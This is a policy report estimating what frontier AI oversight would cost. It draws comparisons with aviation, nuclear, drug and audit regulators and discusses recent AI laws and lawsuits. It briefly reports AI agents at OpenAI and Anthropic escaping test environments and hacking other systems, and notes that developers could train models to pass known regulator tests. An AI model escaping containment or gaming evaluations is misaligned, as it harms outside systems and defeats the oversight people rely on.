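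Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for its risks before an accident. If the law required $10 billion of cover, and an insurer estimated a 1% chance each year of paying out the full amount, the basic premium would be $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would cut the premium by $50 million. That saving would encourage cheap precautions, but not an extra $600 million of monitoring. Insurers would also have to set premiums for disasters that have never happened, so they might charge careful and careless developers much the same.

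### What compliance costs, and other objections

Compliance would take about 0.02% of revenue for the developer in the example, although the laws' opponents argue that it diverts money and attention from better uses. An illustrative compliance department of 20 people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, and the $6 million audit would bring the total to $16 million. That is less than the cost of a week of safety research under the middle budget, and much of the money would pay for reports that the leading companies already publish.

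The same $16 million would be 3.2% of revenue for a company that had just passed the states' $500 million threshold. This supports the objection that regulation favours large firms, though companies below the threshold escape most of the duties. The FRONTIER Act could weigh more heavily on start-ups. A company would have to hire an auditor once its revenue over three years had reached $50 million and its spending on AI development over the same period had reached $1 billion. Its compliance bill could equal nearly all of its average annual revenue, or about 5% of its average annual development spending. Such a company could probably afford the bill, since it would already have raised $1 billion, but the burden would be far greater than for Anthropic.

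Conflicting state rules seem a smaller problem so far. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) warned of an "emerging patchwork" and noted that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considered the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argued that they amount to a national standard in practice. The texts of the laws support that view, since a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an Illinois auditor will meet most of the other states' requirements too. The patchwork would become a real burden if another state required a different kind of audit, or if two states gave opposite instructions about the same model.

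A national law would remove that danger but could also remove protection. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for the ban. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, but if a later administration weakened those rules, states could not add stricter ones of their own.

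Political misuse is the most serious objection to giving officials the power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee, and a president might want to punish a company that had criticised him or help one that had supported him. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without notice if the danger seemed too urgent to give notice first. Courts could not review the order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. At the lower estimate, a 45-day delay would cost the company about $465 million, even if the accusation proved false.

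The bill gives companies some protection. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. Federal officials could not use other laws to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring a court's approval within a few days of a provisional order would protect companies better while still letting the government act immediately in an emergency.

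### Three early tests

California's suit against OpenAI will test whether older laws can cover failures that the new ones do not. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, whereas the unfair-competition law behind the suit also allows the court orders and surrender of profits that the attorney general wants. Fines under that law can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the at least 53 incidents that OpenAI allegedly kept from the public, the maximum would be about $130,000 per defendant. If it instead counted each misled customer, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act would probably still allow such suits, because it lets states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

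Private groups are trying to use the courts to stop AI development. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs cite warnings from the companies' own leaders, which show that the companies knew of a risk, but the plaintiffs must also show that building the models is unlawful. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the unfair-competition law have also had to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the feared disaster has not happened. A court may be more willing to order a particular safeguard than to stop development.

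The European Commission can impose the largest fines but may have trouble applying them to accidents during testing. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that any penalty for it would be retroactive.

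If the Commission overcomes these objections, a fine based on Anthropic's 2026 turnover could exceed $1 billion, since the company earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of that year. Even without a fine, the Commission could demand internal documents and access to the models, and a company that refused would risk a separate penalty.

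## What does oversight cost in other dangerous industries?

Public oversight of aviation, medicines and nuclear power in the United States costs roughly 0.5% to 2% of what those industries earn. For a frontier AI industry earning $150 billion a year, the same shares would fund a regulator costing about $700 million to $2.6 billion a year. But revenue is a poor guide to how much checking AI needs. An estimate based on the inspectors and tests that a dozen developers would require is lower, at roughly $300 million to $800 million. The public bodies that test AI models have much less than that. In other industries, the cost to companies of following the rules is usually much larger than the regulator's budget.

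### Aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants AI regulation to follow the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA spends most of its money directing air traffic. Safety oversight and certification took $1.80 billion of its roughly $22.6 billion in fiscal 2026, according to its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *US Airlines gained $6.0 billion in 2025, a decrease over 2024* (2026) puts passenger airlines' operating revenue at $252.6 billion, so oversight costs about 0.7% of that revenue. The true share is lower, because the same staff also supervise private pilots and drones, and the revenue figure leaves out aircraft manufacturers.

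Passengers pay most of the Federal Aviation Administration's operating costs through taxes on tickets and fuel. These taxes go into a trust fund that covers about 95% of those costs.

The FAA's safety organisation had 7,477 employees in January 2026, according to the agency's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* reported that they include 4,086 inspectors and 728 engineers. The organisation oversees about 7,000 air operators and 1,300 manufacturers, and only 57 of its non-supervisory inspectors cover the manufacture of large aircraft.

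The FAA delegates much of the checking. It has authorised 72 organisations, mostly in design and manufacturing, to approve certain work on its behalf. A manufacturer's employees may inspect their own company's designs. This gives the FAA expertise it could not easily hire and moves much of the cost to the companies.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and showed how delegation can fail. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not fully understand the change, and the agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Some of Boeing's authorised employees also said managers had pressured them. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere.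 The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, as much as the FAA spends on safety oversight in eleven years.

A regulator that delegates needs enough experts of its own to notice what a company has left out, and it must protect the company's checkers from their managers. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, but the FAA did not publish the order carrying out some of the main changes until fiscal 2025. The order includes a procedure for dealing with interference. In January 2024, before it was published, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Broderick reported in *FAA Seeks Slight Funding Boost For Modernization And Safety* that the agency wanted more positions for inspections at Boeing and other manufacturers.

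AI developers also do most of their own safety testing, but their testers answer only to the company. A law could copy the useful part of the aviation system by making some of them answerable to a regulator as well, which would cost the government little. The 737 MAX case suggests it would be unwise to do this before the regulator has its own specialists.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear plant owners pay directly for their oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a budget of $971.5 million for fiscal 2026, of which $682.4 million is for operating power reactors, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The reactor portion comes to about $7.2 million for each of the country's 95 reactors. Owners pay an annual fee of $5.554 million per reactor, plus $337 an hour for NRC services such as inspections and licence reviews.

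US reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, their annual revenue would be $39 billion, and the NRC's work on them costs about 1.75% of that.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, where they can watch the work every day, and sends specialists from its regional offices. It had the equivalent of 485 full-time staff for reactor oversight in fiscal 2026, about five per power reactor, and planned to cut this to 445 in 2027.

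The companies' own costs are larger than the regulator's. Nuclear plants, for example, must be able to defeat a specified kind of armed attack. An illustrative force of 150 guards at $120,000 each would cost $18 million a year, two and a half times what the NRC spends per reactor.

On-site inspectors did not prevent a dangerous failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that it had wanted to limit the financial damage to the owner. An AI regulator would face the same temptation, since delaying a model can cost its developer hundreds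 of millions of dollars.

The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to review each site. INPO spent $113.1 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*, or about $1.2 million per reactor. Operators have a selfish reason to pay, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

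Frontier developers share some of that interest, and a body the size of INPO would cost them about $9.4 million each if twelve of them split the bill. But an OpenAI researcher who reviewed Anthropic's training methods might learn something that would ruin Anthropic's business, which is unlikely when a nuclear engineer visits another plant. Self-inspection also misses problems. An NRC staff member told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

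### Medicines

Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence, and the companies pay part of the cost. In fiscal 2027 they pay $4.6 million to file an application with clinical data, plus an annual programme fee of $416,857, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The FDA's base fee revenue from prescription, generic, biosimilar and over-the-counter drugs comes to about $2.29 billion before adjustments. That is a little under 0.5% of the roughly $500 billion that Americans spend on medicines each year after discounts. Taxpayers contribute too, so the full cost of oversight is higher.

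Most of the FDA's work on new drugs is reading evidence, which takes thousands of reviewers. Companies pay far more to produce that evidence than they pay in fees. A typical large trial for a new drug's approval costs around $20 million, so two would cost almost nine times the application fee. Estimates of the total cost of developing a drug, including spending on drugs that fail, range from several hundred million dollars to more than $2 billion. Companies would do much of this research anyway, but the law determines how good the final evidence must be.

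Regulators need money to monitor what they have approved, because some harms become clear only when very large numbers of people use a product. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The original law on drug fees let the FDA spend them only on reviewing applications, but Congress later allowed other uses. An AI regulator whose fees paid only for tests before release would have no money to investigate accidents during internal use, such as the one at OpenAI in July.

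### Company accounts

Checking a company's accounts resembles checking an AI developer's claims about safety, although false accounts aren't physically dangerous. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, made listed companies report on their internal financial controls. An outside auditor must also check those controls at larger companies. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the audit firms.

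The board's 2025 budget of about $400 million came mostly from fees on listed companies. That is about 0.002% of those companies' combined revenue of roughly $20 trillion. The board can cost this little because it inspects only a sample of the auditors' work and the companies pay for the audits.

Financial Executives International, a professional association, surveyed companies with average revenue of about $5 billion and found that the new rules on controls cost them an average of $4.36 million in the first year, or 0.09% of revenue. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the average cost of compliance had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after it told companies and auditors to focus on the most important controls. The two surveys covered different companies, but the later one suggests that compliance becomes cheaper once companies and auditors agree on which controls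 matter most. AI developers may also pay most in the first few years.

Inspectors can weaken oversight by leaking their plans. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, partly through people the firm had hired from the board. They used the lists to review and improve the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI developers often hire evaluators too, and a developer that knew which tests a regulator would run could train its model to pass them.

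### Regulators that depend on fees

Fees spare taxpayers and can raise money quickly. The NRC expects fees to cover $818.8 million of its 2026 budget, about 84%. Drug fees began in 1992, when the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications. According to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the agency hired more reviewers and promised to meet performance goals. American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* says decisions became faster and more predictable. A legal trigger is meant to ensure the fees add to public funding rather than replace it.

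A regulator that has promised speed in return for money has a reason to hurry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also begun to cap its charges for some reviews, following an executive order. If a review proves harder than expected and costs more than the cap, the agency must find the rest of the money elsewhere.

The FDA's power to collect drug fees expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says that as past deadlines approached, the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers. An AI regulator would be safer with a permanent power to charge fees, because specialists with offers from frontier developers would not wait for Congress to vote.

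The NRC's steady income has not guaranteed steady oversight. One of its commissioners told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). In March the commission approved changes that, combined with others, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by citing 25 years of safe operation and improving performance.

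In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the NRC's decision to phase out the mock attacks it runs to test plants' guards, and accused the Trump administration of interfering with the agency. Although the NRC planned to inspect plants less, the annual fee owners pay per reactor rose by about 4% in 2026, partly because the agency's budget also covers expenses such as moving offices.

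### What public AI bodies have

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year (nearly $90 million) and more than 100 technical staff. It is probably the best-funded public body that tests frontier models, but it has no legal power to demand access to them or stop a release.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, about a seventh of what METR raised in six months. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's average cost of about $350,000 per employee, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and no computing power.

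The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. It has the strongest powers of the three, but only some of its staff work on the safety of the most capable models. Others promote the use of AI in Europe or support research.

### AI at other industries' prices

The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that frontier developers together earn $150 billion. Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

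| Industry | Public oversight per year | Industry revenue | Share | Same share of $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | $1.80 billion | $253 billion | 0.71% | $1.1 billion |
| Nuclear power | $0.68 billion | About $39 billion | 1.75% | $2.6 billion |
| Medicines | $2.29 billion (fees only) | About $500 billion | 0.46% | $0.7 billion |
| Company accounts | About $0.4 billion | About $20 trillion | 0.002% | $3 million |

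The highest result is almost 900 times the lowest, so anyone can argue for a large or a small AI regulator by choosing which industry to compare it with. Results also vary widely within a single industry, depending on the method of comparison. Overseeing twelve AI developers would cost $86 million a year at the NRC's cost per reactor, but $2.6 billion if oversight cost the same share of revenue as it does for reactors. The difference is so large because an average reactor earns about $410 million a year, which Anthropic earns in little more than two days.

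Revenue also has little to do with how dangerous a developer's work is. A company could build a dangerous model for internal use and earn nothing from it.

The small number of developers should make oversight cheaper. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, because frontier training needs huge and visible data centres. He expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what companies spend on development. He acknowledged that his argument would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for large concentrations of chips. A regulator might then have to watch hundreds of companies.

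AI products change much faster than reactors or aircraft. An airliner can stay in production for decades with occasional changes, whereas an AI developer may release several important models a year and change the software around them every week. The FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug is ten months, by which time an AI model might be obsolete. A ten-month wait would cost a large developer more than $3 billion in sales, at the lower of the earlier estimates of $310 million a month. The regulator, like an auditor, would do better to work alongside the developer all year, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

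Those inspectors can compare what they see with detailed technical rules. AI has few settled standards, so a regulator would have to spend part of its budget working out what to measure.

AI also lacks a long accident record. If no disaster has happened in n years of operation, a standard rule of thumb gives 3/n as the highest yearly rate reasonably consistent with that record. The NRC's 25 years cover about 2,400 reactor-years without a meltdown, which puts the limit at about 0.13% per reactor per year. Twelve AI developers with three years each and no catastrophe would have only 36 developer-years, which would put the limit at about 8% per developer per year. Even that limit would be too low, because the rule assumes that the danger stays the same, whereas newer models are more capable. An AI regulator therefore could not yet justify lighter inspections the way the NRC has.

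### Counting the work instead

Another way to estimate an AI regulator's budget is to count the staff each of its jobs would need. Suppose it had ten people working at each of twelve developers, 100 central testers, and 80 staff to write standards, investigate accidents and enforce the rules. Ten per developer is generous compared with the NRC's five or so per reactor or the six METR employees at Anthropic, but a frontier developer is larger and less familiar to inspectors. At $600,000 each, the 300 staff would cost $180 million a year.

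The regulator would also repeat some of the developers' tests. If each developer built four important models a year, repeating a fifth of the testing at the earlier estimate of $13 million per round would cost about $125 million. This would bring the total to just over $300 million, or $25 million per developer. If the tests met the higher standard, at $50 million per round, and staff cost $1 million each, the total would rise to about $780 million, mostly because of the more thorough tests.

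Pay could still be the hardest part. In fiscal 2025 the FAA hired 338 inspectors and lost 424. It offers some new inspectors a $25,000 bonus, which would mean very little to someone whom a frontier developer would pay $1 million. The regulator would have to either pay far more than other agencies or borrow staff from outside evaluators.

If developers split a $300 million budget equally, as reactor owners do with their annual fee, each would pay $25 million. That would be about 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue but 5% for a company with revenue of $500 million. Charging in proportion to revenue would reduce the smaller company's share to $1 million. It would also make the regulator depend heavily on its two or three largest payers, so the law should fix the charge in advance so that they can't bargain over it.

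Costs would multiply if every government built its own regulator. Three regulators at $300 million each would cost $900 million and test many of the same models. Aviation authorities avoid some of this duplication by relying on one another's approvals. But this can spread one authority's mistakes, as it did when many countries relied on the FAA's flawed approval of the 737 MAX. For AI, governments could share routine test results and still repeat the few tests that decide whether a dangerous model is released.
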